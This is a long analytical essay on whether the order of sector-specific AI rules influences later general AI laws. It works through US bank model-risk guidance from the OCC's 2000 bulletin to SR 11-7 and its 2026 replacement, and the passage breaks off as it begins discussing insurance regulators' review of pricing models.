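# Does the order in which sectors get AI rules shape later rules?

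## What it would mean for order to matter

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through two kinds of rule. A sector rule is a law, regulation or piece of official guidance that applies to one field, such as insurance or banking. A general AI law, which lawyers also call horizontal, covers AI across many fields. A bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan may fall under both its supervisor's guidance on quantitative models and, in some places, a general law on automated decisions about people.

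The division is much older than AI. Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist (2006), in *Contemporary Regulatory Policy*, distinguish economic regulation, which commonly targets one sector through an agency whose powers end at that sector's edge, from social regulation of matters such as workplace safety, pollution and equal opportunity, which applies across the economy. In the United States economic regulation dominated the Progressive Era and the New Deal, and social regulation took over after the late 1960s. American AI rules have moved in roughly the same direction in about fifteen years. These are the main ones, with their counterparts abroad:

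- April 2011: The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issue SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of quantitative models.
- August 2019: Illinois enacts a law on the use of AI to analyze video job interviews.
- July 2021: Colorado bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate.
- December 2021: New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, becomes law.
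- March 2022: China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- December 2022: The US Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for later changes to a medical device along with the device itself.
- August 2023: China's interim rules on generative AI take effect.
- December 2023: The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state insurance regulators, adopts a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI.
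- May 2024: Colorado enacts a general AI law.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act, a general law, enters into force.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, on the developers of the most advanced AI models.
- 2026: Colorado repeals its general law and replaces it with one on automated decision-making technology.
- 2026: EU lawmakers postpone the AI Act's toughest duties, some of them until 2028.

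### Four possible effects

An early sector rule could affect a later rule in four ways. A template effect occurs when the later rule reuses the text, structure or procedure of the earlier one. For example, a state might require all its employers to undergo New York City's bias audit. A vocabulary effect occurs when later rule-makers adopt an earlier field's terms along with the meanings its firms and regulators gave them. A legislature that borrows the phrase "unfair discrimination" from traditional insurance law, for example, may end up forbidding only price differences that expected costs do not justify.

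The other two effects concern institutions more than wording. A capacity effect occurs when early regulation gives an agency staff, skills, data or powers that it uses later. For example, a supervisor that hired statisticians to examine banks' credit models might find that they can also examine machine-learning systems. Eisner and colleagues note that policymakers often try to fit new initiatives to their organizations' existing capacities. A carve-out effect occurs when a later general law exempts a field with earlier rules, or treats it as already complying. Colorado's 2024 law did this for insurers already covered by the state's insurance law.

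Vocabulary is the hardest of the four to detect because a way of talking can spread without anyone copying a sentence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for it in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach examined how their accounts of what AI is and does served as arguments for some forms of governance and against others. Leach chose early hearings because of the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that people have the most freedom of choice when a technology first appears, before investment and habit fix their choices in place.

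### Path dependence, weak and strong

Path dependence usually means that early choices make later departures from them harder, though many writers use the term more loosely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, separates a broad meaning from a narrow one. In the broad meaning, which Pierson takes from William Sewell, earlier events affect the possible outcomes of a later sequence of events. The path need not be hard to leave, and an early step may even matter because it provokes a reaction in another direction. In the narrow meaning, which comes from Margaret Levi, a process is path dependent only if turning back becomes very difficult after the first steps. Pierson adopts the narrow meaning, partly because the broad one can amount to the unhelpful remark that history matters.

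These meanings correspond roughly to two claims about AI rules. The weak claim is that earlier rules influenced later ones, and the strong claim is that a different order would have led to lasting differences. If a general law copies its impact assessment (a firm's own written review of the harms a system may cause) from an earlier insurance rule, the weak claim is true. The strong claim also requires that, without the insurance rule, the legislature would have written something different and that the difference would have lasted.

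Pierson illustrates the narrow meaning with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the share of the drawn color from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. So the proportions settle, but nobody can predict where, and the urn may end up almost all red, almost all black or anywhere in between. The first draw has a large effect on the outcome. When it is red, red ends up in the majority in about three large urns out of four.

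Economists say such a process has increasing returns. Each step in one direction makes another more likely, because staying becomes more attractive relative to switching. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to this because political institutions are designed to resist change, those who hold authority can use it to enlarge their advantage, and a policy's results are often too ambiguous for anyone to tell that it was a mistake. In regulation, the most likely source of increasing returns is money already spent. Firms that have hired compliance staff and bought audit software to satisfy one rule have a reason to want the next rule to be similar.

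The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, divides the idea into three strands. The first is increasing returns. In the second, which comes from biology, law evolves in bursts constrained by its own history. The third, sequencing, comes from rational choice theory. When several actors choose among competing options one step at a time, the order of the steps can decide the result.

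The order in which legislators vote on options can decide which one wins. Suppose three equal blocs are choosing among a sector rule, a general law and no rule. The first bloc ranks the options in that order. The second wants a general law, and would rather have no rule than a sector rule that reduces the pressure for a general one. The third wants no rule, but prefers a sector rule to a general law. Two of the three blocs then prefer the sector rule to the general law, two prefer the general law to no rule, and two prefer no rule to the sector rule. If the legislature votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins.

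Hathaway writes about courts in common law countries, where the duty to follow precedent makes later decisions depend on earlier ones by design. Legislatures have no such duty and can repeal their own laws, as Colorado's did with one it had passed two years before. Some agencies fall between courts and legislatures. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, an essay on the US Federal Trade Commission, treats the commission's privacy cases as a variant of common law and warns that moving from precedent to precedent can close off policy options.

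Only factors outside the law itself can make a statute hard to reverse, and delay can add to the difficulty. The financial law scholar Philipp Paech points out in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that the EU chose to exempt AI systems deployed before its new deadlines. The longer the postponement, the more systems are in place before the rules apply.

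### Salience

Pierson, in *Not Just What, but When* (2000), criticizes most social scientists for taking a "snapshot" view of politics, which explains an outcome by conditions at the time, and calls for "moving pictures" instead. A snapshot of a general AI law would show the lobbyists, polls and votes of the year it passed, while a moving picture would also show the earlier years, when specialists were writing the sector rules and few others were paying attention.

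In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley argued that regulatory politics varies systematically with an issue's complexity and its salience, meaning how much attention it gets from the public and the press. He named four common patterns. Complex issues that few people follow lead to "board room" politics, conducted largely between regulators and business. Complex issues that many people follow lead to "operating room" politics, in which elected politicians take an interest but still depend on experts. Simpler issues lead to "hearing room" politics when the public cares about them and to "street level" politics, conducted by front-line officials, when it does not. Early guidance on banks' statistical models looks like a board room issue, and AI in hiring could be a hearing room issue.

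Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, developed the point about business by studying hostile takeovers. Takeover rules have large consequences, including layoffs, but the public rarely pays attention to them, so parties and legislatures mostly stay away and organized managers get to make the rules. According to Culpepper, managers rely on superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and campaign donations matter much less. Culpepper sums this up as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, added that handing an issue to a committee of experts favors business, because firms appoint or employ many of the experts. Media coverage is the main check, since voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are watching.

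The order in which sectors get rules can matter for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the early text. If firms and their regulators settle a definition while nobody else is interested, it is already there when the subject becomes controversial. Legislators who would never have let an industry write a general AI law might still borrow definitions from a sector rule that the industry helped to write.

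The theory has limits, though, partly because salience can change quickly. In *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, Morgan and Ibsen (2021) recount how executive pay in Switzerland became a public issue after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and how 67.9 percent of voters approved curbs on it in 2013 over business opposition. Business can also win on a salient issue. Morgan and Ibsen describe German banks that campaigned openly against EU capital requirements, persuaded other firms and unions that credit for small companies was at stake, and got the requirements loosened. An industry can therefore shape a high-salience law directly, without help from an earlier low-salience one.

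Researchers can measure salience in several imperfect ways. They can count press articles about a rule in the months before its adoption. Opinion polls help with the largest issues but are nearly useless for technical ones. Researchers can also look at votes, since a bill that passes unanimously without debate probably attracted little attention, although it may simply have had no opponents.

For agency rules, the best measure is probably the number and type of people who comment on a draft. In *The Interest Ecology of Financial Regulation*, Pagliari and Young (2016) used it to study 250 consultations held between 1999 and 2013 by financial regulators in the United States, in Europe and at the international level. Groups from outside business, such as unions, consumer organizations and research institutes, sent fewer than 6 percent of the letters, compared with about 11 to 20 percent in comparable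 studies of other fields. Pagliari and Young also coded a sample of the letters by whether the writer wanted the proposed rule stricter, looser or unchanged. The regulated firms were the most likely to want it looser, other businesses mostly sided with them, and almost half of the limited opposition came from within business. If a sector rule drew a similar mix of comments, the regulated industry had a good chance of setting its terms.

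### Evidence from outside AI

The best measurements of copying between regulators come from the law professors Jennifer Nou and Julian Nyarko. They took the rules that US federal agencies published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, from 2000 through 2020 and split them into paragraphs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Regulatory Diffusion* (2023), an algorithm then scored the paragraphs' similarity from 0 (no connection) to 1 (an exact copy), and Nou and Nyarko counted anything above 0.5 as borrowed. They report in *Regulatory Diffusion* that the borrowed share of new paragraphs rose from under 3 percent in 2000 to over 10 percent by 2020.

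Copying jumped in 2017, the first year of the Trump administration, even though agencies issued fewer new rules that year. Nou and Nyarko suspect that short staffing was the cause. If they are right, agencies copy more when they have less time to think, which would favor existing text. Some agencies are also copied far more than others. The Treasury was the source of the most copied paragraphs, while the largest number of agencies copied from the Department of Justice.

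Individual cases are better evidence of motive than the totals are. In 2000, twenty-one agencies copied most of the Department of Education's 1980 rules on sex discrimination, explaining that the public already knew those rules and that the department had led enforcement. In 2015, the Commerce Department proposed taking definitions for its export rules from the State Department's arms rules. The two sets of rules had diverged over decades and often used the same words differently. The first case is a template effect and the second is a vocabulary effect. In both, the later agencies named their source.

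When an agency copies text from another agency's rule, the text can keep its earlier interpretation. Nou and Nyarko favor the principle that judges should interpret similar regulations similarly, and propose ways to decide when it applies. If a court follows that principle, its ruling on the first agency's rule would in practice also bind the agencies that borrowed the wording. This is one way a template effect could lead to a vocabulary effect, and it would make the borrowed clause harder to reinterpret later.

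All this supports the weak claim well but the strong one much less, because a similarity score cannot show what the borrowing agency would have written with nothing to borrow.

In research on the sequencing of climate policy, Jonas Meckling, Michael Pahle and others make a bolder claim about order, that an early measure can change who will fight for a later one. They hold that governments can reach strict climate measures by starting with popular ones. Subsidies for wind and solar power create firms and workers with a stake in clean energy, and they bring its cost down. A carbon price that would have failed at the start then has more supporters and costs voters less. Germany and California are the usual examples. However, voters in both places may have cared about the environment all along, in which case the same preference produced both the subsidies and the carbon price.

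The argument may not carry over to AI. An audit requirement for hiring tools creates auditors, who might lobby for audits elsewhere. But a sector that already has rules it accepts may focus on staying exempt from the general law, in which case the early rule would weaken the coalition for the later one.

### Rival explanations and four tests

A later rule can resemble an earlier one without having been influenced by it. Both may draw on a common source, such as an international definition of AI or a directive from a higher authority. In the 2000s, federal agencies allowed grants to religious organizations but not for "inherently religious" activities because they were all responding to the same executive order from President George W. Bush. The same interest group may also have lobbied on both rules. According to The Regulatory Review, one reason Nou and Nyarko give for copying is that interest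 groups propose similar language to different agencies.

New technology is a third possibility. Legislatures that took up AI in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may have been reacting to it rather than to one another. Drafters may also copy a clause because it works, which still counts as influence and so satisfies the weak claim. But if the clause is clearly the best answer to the problem, other drafters would have found it eventually, and the order of events would have affected only when they adopted it.

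Four tests help separate these possibilities in a given case. The first is whether there is traceable text or a drafting record. Shared boilerplate such as "reasonable care" is weak evidence because lawyers everywhere use it. An unusual phrase or an odd list of exceptions is better evidence, and a statement by the drafters, like the Commerce Department's in 2015, is better still. Even if two texts match perfectly, both may come from a third, so the search has to include earlier documents and lobbyists' proposals.

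The second test is whether the drafters had alternatives. Competing bills, rejected amendments and different rules in neighboring states show that the problem had more than one workable answer, so the drafters' choice of the older text needs explaining. If every expert recommended the same clause, its reappearance is weak evidence that order mattered.

A third test is whether the borrowed element survives the repeal of its source. Survival suggests that the element has gained support of its own, which the strong claim requires, though it can also mean only that nobody got around to amending the rule. The evidence from the grant rules for religious organizations is mixed. President Obama's 2010 executive order used "explicitly religious" in place of the older phrase, which advisers had called confusing, but it did not specifically require agencies to change their rules. Nine large agencies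 kept the old wording until 2016 and then changed it together, and others followed in 2017, after Obama had left office. The older phrase outlasted its source by about six years, which is a real delay but hardly lock-in.

The last test is to compare similar places that adopted their rules in a different order. If a state with no earlier insurance rule ends up with the same general AI law as a state that had one, the insurance rule probably made little lasting difference. This test bears most directly on the strong claim, but it is the hardest to run. There are few general AI laws to compare, and the places that have them differ in much besides the order of their rules. Legislatures also read one another's bills, so a state that never regulated insurers' algorithms may still have copied its general law from one that did.

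## Bank guidance on model risk

Banks relied on statistical models long before anyone proposed regulating AI. They use models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to estimate how much capital they need to survive a bad year. Supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger that a model is wrong or that someone uses a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. Model risk management is the practice of listing, testing and overseeing models so that their errors do not cause losses. The main American text on it was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011 and replaced in April 2026.

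### How supervisors came to write it

Supervisors began relying on banks' models before they had a policy on the models' errors. In 1996 the Basel Committee, where supervisors from the major economies agree on standards, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Brown, McGourty and Schuermann (2015) point out in *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* that the term "model risk" does not appear in that document. All three worked for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman and had long built and validated models, so they had a professional interest in the subject.

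The 1998 failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was an early warning about model risk. In one typical trade, the fund bought corporate bonds and bet against US Treasuries, assuming a correlation of about 96 percent between the two. The position's monthly volatility was about 8 percent under that assumption, but would have been about 19 percent if the correlation fell to 85 percent. The actual correlation had been as low as 75 percent only six years earlier.

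In May 2000 the OCC sent national banks *Model Validation* (OCC, 2000), nine pages of guidance that called for an independent check of each model before use, a catalogue of models and regular comparison of predictions with results. The guidance also covered purchased software, because banks that tested vendors' models often found serious errors in them. OCC examiners then began checking banks' validation processes, and in 2006 the agency held a workshop on credit-scoring models. According to the workshop's published proceedings (OCC, 2006), the banking industry and the OCC worked out the principles of validation together.

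This guidance did not prevent the model failures of the 2008 financial crisis. Many banks valued bundles of mortgages with the Gaussian copula, a formula that held constant the tendency of loans to default together, although experts knew its flaws. Banks' models of their own capital needs also failed. Banks typically aimed to hold enough capital that losses would exhaust it only about once in 2,000 years. Brown and colleagues report that four of sixteen institutions with published estimates lost at least one and a half times their estimate in a single year. Supervisors had not formally reviewed such models because banks used them for internal purposes.

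The crisis also made supervisors themselves depend more on models. From 2009 the Federal Reserve tested whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession. A bank in the program commonly built 50 to 150 models for the tests. So by 2011 the Federal Reserve had its own reasons to want reliable models.

Much of the wording of SR 11-7 came from the OCC's older text, so the crisis explains the guidance's wider scope better than its wording. The OCC's 2000 bulletin divided a model into an input component, a processing component and a reporting component that translates estimates "into useful business information". SR 11-7 repeated that sentence in 2011 with a few words removed. The agencies also reused, almost word for word, a warning about subjective judgment and a rule on who may alter a model's code. The old catalogue became the model inventory, and three procedures for validation became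 three "core elements". A footnote cites the 2000 bulletin. This is a clear template effect, although the OCC was partly reusing its own text.

Few people outside banking had a reason to notice SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued as a letter to the officer in charge of supervision at each of its regional banks. The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), lists three staff members as contacts and mentions neither a draft nor public comments. One of them, David Palmer, was a primary author of the guidance, according to *David Palmer*, a profile by the research organization FinRegLab. The agencies based the text on "supervisory and industry experience" and wrote that many of the practices in it were already common.

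Congress did not get involved until 2019, when banks had been following SR 11-7 for eight years. That year Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office, which does legal and audit work for Congress, whether the guidance was legally a rule. The GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that it was and that the Federal Reserve had to submit it to Congress for review. If the agencies never published a draft, there are no comment letters to count, but everything else fits what Gormley calls "board room" politics between regulators and business.

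### What banks had to do

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be expert judgments, but the output must be a quantity. The definition does not depend on the technique, so a simple regression and a neural network could both qualify.

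Eight years after the crash, *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that some banks thought the definition of a model covered even the spreadsheets they used to rate customers. It also reported that banks were trying to avoid the rules by claiming that a model was something else, or by building "super models" that generated other models and validating only the super models.

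Every model went into an inventory with its purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. A single bank-wide inventory makes it easier to spot models that share an input than separate lists in each department do. If a mortgage model and a credit card model both rely on the same unemployment forecast, for example, a mistake in the forecast can cause errors in both.

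The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies held that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has little incentive to find faults if their bonus rises when a model launches on time, and even a skilled statistician has no influence if the head of lending can ignore them. Banks therefore had to give control staff the authority to restrict a model's use.

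Validation had three parts. Evaluation of conceptual soundness examined a model's design and the evidence behind it. Ongoing monitoring checked that the model still worked as intended when customers, products or markets changed. Outcomes analysis compared the model's estimates with what happened. The agencies wanted more rigor for more important models and a review of every model at least once a year.

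### A credit-scoring model, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the probability that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. Its analysts combine income, debts and payment history into a score *s* and convert the score into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). An applicant with a score of −3.5 has an estimated default probability of about 2.9 percent. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated probability is below 5 percent.

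The output is a quantity, so this is a model. The bank enters it in the inventory for use with personal loans only. If the small-business department later wants to use it, the bank has to check whether it works for small businesses.

A validator who did not build the model then examines its design. The analysts had repayment records only for people the bank had lent to before, so the model may misjudge applicants unlike past borrowers. If all the records come from years of low unemployment, it may also underestimate losses in a recession. The validator also changes some inputs slightly to test the model's stability. If a 1 percent change in income doubles the estimated risk, something is probably wrong.

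Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it. Staff compare its estimates with a benchmark, such as data from a credit bureau, and investigate large differences. They also track overrides, cases where a loan officer goes against the model. If officers approve 500 people whom the model would have rejected, and these borrowers default no more often than the rest, the officers apparently know something the model leaves out. Under SR 11-7, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, was often a sign that a model needed revision.

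In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 percent probability of default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the number of defaults would fall between 267 and 333 about 95 percent of the time. A count of 390 would then be very unlikely to occur by chance. But a recession can cause many defaults at once, so the true range is wider, and the validator has to judge whether the model or the economy explains a high count. If the bank adjusts the model, it runs the old and new versions side by side to see which predicts better.

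This procedure does not require the bank to check whether it treated applicants fairly. The agencies defined model risk by its consequences for the bank, such as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation, and left discrimination in lending to other laws. A legislature that borrows the procedure for hiring or insurance has to add its own test for harm to the people being assessed.

### Copies, citations and resemblances

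The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, copied SR 11-7 most directly, adopting it in June 2017 with only technical changes. Outside the United States, its early influence came through supervision. Risk.net found no comparable guidance abroad when it wrote about SR 11-7, but British and Swiss supervisors were already pressing their banks to follow SR 11-7.

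Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its own principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. Their definition of a model repeats SR 11-7's phrase "quantitative method, system, or approach" and lists the same four kinds of theory in the same order, though it allows the output to be qualitative. Such specific shared wording, after years of pressure on banks to follow SR 11-7, is strong evidence that the regulator copied from it.

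Canada's bank and insurance supervisor issued its guideline E-23 for deposit-taking institutions in 2017. In September 2025 it published a wider version, due to take effect in May 2027, that also covers insurers and includes AI and machine learning in the definition of a model. The definition divides a model into input, processing and result components, much as the OCC did in 2000. This division probably reached Canada through SR 11-7, although the Canadian wording is looser than the British.

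The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, took the ideas beyond finance. Its voluntary AI framework of 2023 is structured differently from the bank guidance, around four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The playbook that accompanies it lists SR 11-7 among a great many references and recommends "effective challenge" of decisions about AI systems. The citation shows only that the drafters had read the bank guidance and found the phrase useful.

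The evidence that SR 11-7 influenced the US housing finance regulator and Singapore is mostly that their guidance resembles it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency issued model risk guidance for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2013, and a bulletin on AI and machine learning in 2022. It had seen the same mortgage models fail as the bank supervisors had, so it might have reached similar conclusions on its own. In November 2025 Singapore's central bank proposed AI guidelines for financial institutions, covering inventories, ratings of how much each use matters, and controls throughout a system's life. SR 11-7 contains all of these, but by 2025 so did many general AI frameworks. The same caution applies to the AI bulletin that US insurance regulators adopted in 2023 and to the terms from finance that some AI companies use in their safety frameworks.

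### The replacement of April 2026

In April 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, called for repealing SR 11-7. Senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed, Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The timing apparently surprised the industry. One model risk executive described "a state of mass confusion" in Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*.

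The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of the ideas in the 2011 guidance, including effective challenge, all three parts of validation, documentation and checks on vendors' models, and it repeats several sentences almost unchanged. But where the agencies wrote in 2011 that banks "should" do something, they now mostly describe what "sound practice" involves, and they call the model inventory common industry practice. They dropped the annual review and the three-component description of a model, which dated from 2000. They also limited model risk to adverse financial consequences, after they stopped examining banks for reputation risk in 2025.

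The definition of a model is narrower because the method must now be "complex". The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The credit-scoring model above would probably still qualify, but a program that rejects everyone with an income below a fixed amount probably would not.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The consultancy Management Solutions notes that the 2011 text had no such threshold, though it did allow small banks with few models to do less. The FDIC had largely exempted banks with under $1 billion when it adopted the text in 2017, and in 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. The new guidance can still apply to a smaller bank if its models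 are unusually complex or widespread.

The biggest change may be in what examiners can do. The agencies now state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though in a footnote they reserve the right to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner apparently can no longer fault a bank just for lacking an inventory of its models, but could still act if poor oversight of them led to unsafe lending. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap a wider set of limits on supervisory criticism because of AI risks.

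Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies said they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults. Banks still have to decide for themselves how to control anything the guidance leaves out.

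In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. Five agencies had already asked about AI in March 2021, according to Troutman Pepper's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The new request was still only planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to December 2, does not include the request, so its specific questions are unknown.

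Examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group of state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

On November 4 the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substituted for AI. The OCC (2026) applies sixteen components, including testing, documentation, performance monitoring and "independent challenge", mainly to generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these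 systems, but their scope and frequency may need adapting. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but much of the older approach returned for generative AI less than seven months after the agencies had excluded it.

### Did SR 11-7 suit AI?

The main reason to think SR 11-7 suited AI is that it assumed little about technology. Outcomes analysis needs only a model's predictions and the actual results, so a bank can do it even when nobody can explain how the model arrived at a number. SR 11-7 also covered purchased models whose code the bank cannot see, and recommended more sensitivity tests and benchmarking for them. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools for AI. The model risk executives who defended SR 11-7 wanted consistent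 supervision, though their departments also owed much of their size to the guidance.

Critics point to the staff and time the guidance requires. Risk.net reported that model risk teams had grown tenfold and that the number of validations at some large banks had risen from at most 100 a year to nearly 300. Brown and colleagues say each takes four to eight weeks. According to PYMNTS, the Bank Policy Institute has argued that the guidance is ill-suited to AI that can give different answers to the same input. The institute also called for banks to have "comparative parity" with nonbank competitors in a letter quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

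The burden argument seems strongest for small banks with a few purchased models. It is hard to judge for large banks, because the losses that validations prevented are harder to count than the validations themselves. Generative AI fit the 2011 text badly in one respect, since a chatbot's reply is not a quantitative estimate. A yearly review is also of limited use if the vendor changes the model every few months. But a bank can measure how often a chatbot gives customers wrong answers, which is effectively outcomes analysis. Removing the old expectations also has a drawback. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) observes that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

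### Influence and path dependence

The survival of SR 11-7's ideas abroad is only weak evidence of path dependence. Britain and Canada wrote their texts before the American withdrawal, and their regulators have had less than eight months to reconsider. The evidence would be stronger if they kept their rules for years while their banks complained about lightly supervised American rivals. The ideas may also survive because they are sensible. Most statisticians would recommend reviewing a model's logic, monitoring it and comparing its predictions with results, so other regulators would probably have arrived at something similar without SR 11-7, though probably not at the same definition in nearly the same words.

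In the United States, the guidance had created a constituency that would normally make a policy hard to reverse. Banks had hired large staffs and built model inventories, and the people in charge of them wanted to keep the rules. The agencies still removed most of the guidance's force in a single day. Large banks may keep their inventories and validation teams out of habit or prudence, which would show that the practice was harder to reverse than the guidance itself, but it is too early to know.

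The American agencies' exclusion of generative AI looks more like a postponement, made while they were also trying to lighten supervision, than a sign that an early template stops working when the technology changes. FINOS, an industry group for open-source software in finance, describes the agencies as declining to stretch the old framework. But Britain and Canada, which faced the same technology with much the same template, had already stretched it, Britain by allowing qualitative outputs and Canada by naming AI in its definition.

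Of the four possible effects, the template effect is the clearest. It is very strong from the OCC's 2000 bulletin to SR 11-7 and on to the FDIC, strong for Britain, probable for Canada and weak for Singapore. The vocabulary effect is moderate. "Effective challenge" spread beyond banking, but many who use the phrase may not have adopted the banks' narrow idea of harm. There is also some evidence of a capacity effect. OCC examiners had checked validation for years before AI became a priority, and Palmer wrote SR 11-7 and later evaluated banks' use of machine learning. Neither fact shows how much worse supervision would have been without that experience.

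The carve-out effect is limited to cases such as Colorado's 2024 law, which treated banks as compliant if their supervisors already examined them under guidance at least as strict as the law itself. SR 26-2 would make that condition harder to meet, because it is hard to argue that guidance is as strict as a law if banks may ignore it without criticism.

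## Insurance: from rate reviews to AI examinations

Insurance regulators were judging the fairness of statistical models well before they had a policy on AI, because the laws under which they review prices also forbid prices that discriminate unfairly. They could not separate discrimination from the oversight of models as easily as bank supervisors, who left it out of their guidance on models because other laws dealt with it.

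### State departments and the NAIC

Congress left insurance regulation mostly to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Each state's insurance department licenses insurers, checks that they can pay claims and oversees how they treat customers. Car and home insurers generally have to file their rates with the department, and in some states they need its approval before using them. Departments also conduct examinations, in which they can demand a company's internal records. Financial examinations cover solvency, while market conduct examinations cover how the company sells policies, sets prices and pays claims.

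The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), founded in 1871, consists of the chief insurance regulators of the U.S. states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It has no power over insurers. Its members write model laws, handbooks and bulletins, and each state decides which of them to adopt. Copying is therefore a normal way for states to make insurance rules, so identical texts in many states are weaker evidence of path dependence than they would be in another field. It is harder to explain why the NAIC's members chose the words they did.

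### Reviewing a pricing model

Insurers commonly price car and home policies with a generalized linear model (GLM), an extension of ordinary regression. The usual version multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic of the customer. Suppose the base price is $600 and the coefficient for drivers under 25 is 0.262. Since e^0.262 is about 1.30, a young driver pays 30 percent more, or $780. A 10 percent discount for low mileage would bring that down to $702.

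A reviewer can check each of these factors separately. If the 95 percent confidence interval for the age factor runs from 0.95 to 1.78, it includes 1, the value at which age has no effect. The reviewer would probably want better evidence before accepting a 30 percent surcharge.

An NAIC task force of actuaries and other regulators set out this kind of review in a 2020 white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. The paper concentrated on GLMs for personal car and home insurance and listed dozens of items for regulators to request, including data sources, statistical tests and a comparison of predictions with actual claims. Regulators also wanted a "rational explanation" of each variable, meaning a plausible account of how it relates to losses that an educated layperson could understand. The insurer did not have to prove causation. It could easily explain why long commutes are linked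 to more accidents, but would struggle to explain a link between accidents and a customer's email provider.

Few departments had enough people who could do this work, so the NAIC hired specialists to review filed models for any state that asked. The specialists only advise the state, which makes the decision itself. This lets a small department question a complicated model without employing its own statisticians.

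Machine learning made the reviews harder. A gradient-boosted model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, and reviewers can't look up a single factor for age because its effect may depend on all the other variables. The task force kept the white paper's approach and later added lists of questions for tree-based models, such as how many trees the model has, which variables matter most and how the average prediction changes with each variable. The lists kept most of the earlier questions about data and validation.

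Regulators extended methods written for regression to machine learning, though the methods reveal less about these models. Suppose a model adds $200 to the price for young drivers in cities and subtracts $200 for young drivers in rural areas. If there are equal numbers of each, a plot of the average effect of age shows no effect for young drivers. The reviewer would have to know to look at the two groups separately. In a simple GLM, the city and rural effects would either appear in the list of factors or be absent from the model.

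### What "unfair discrimination" means

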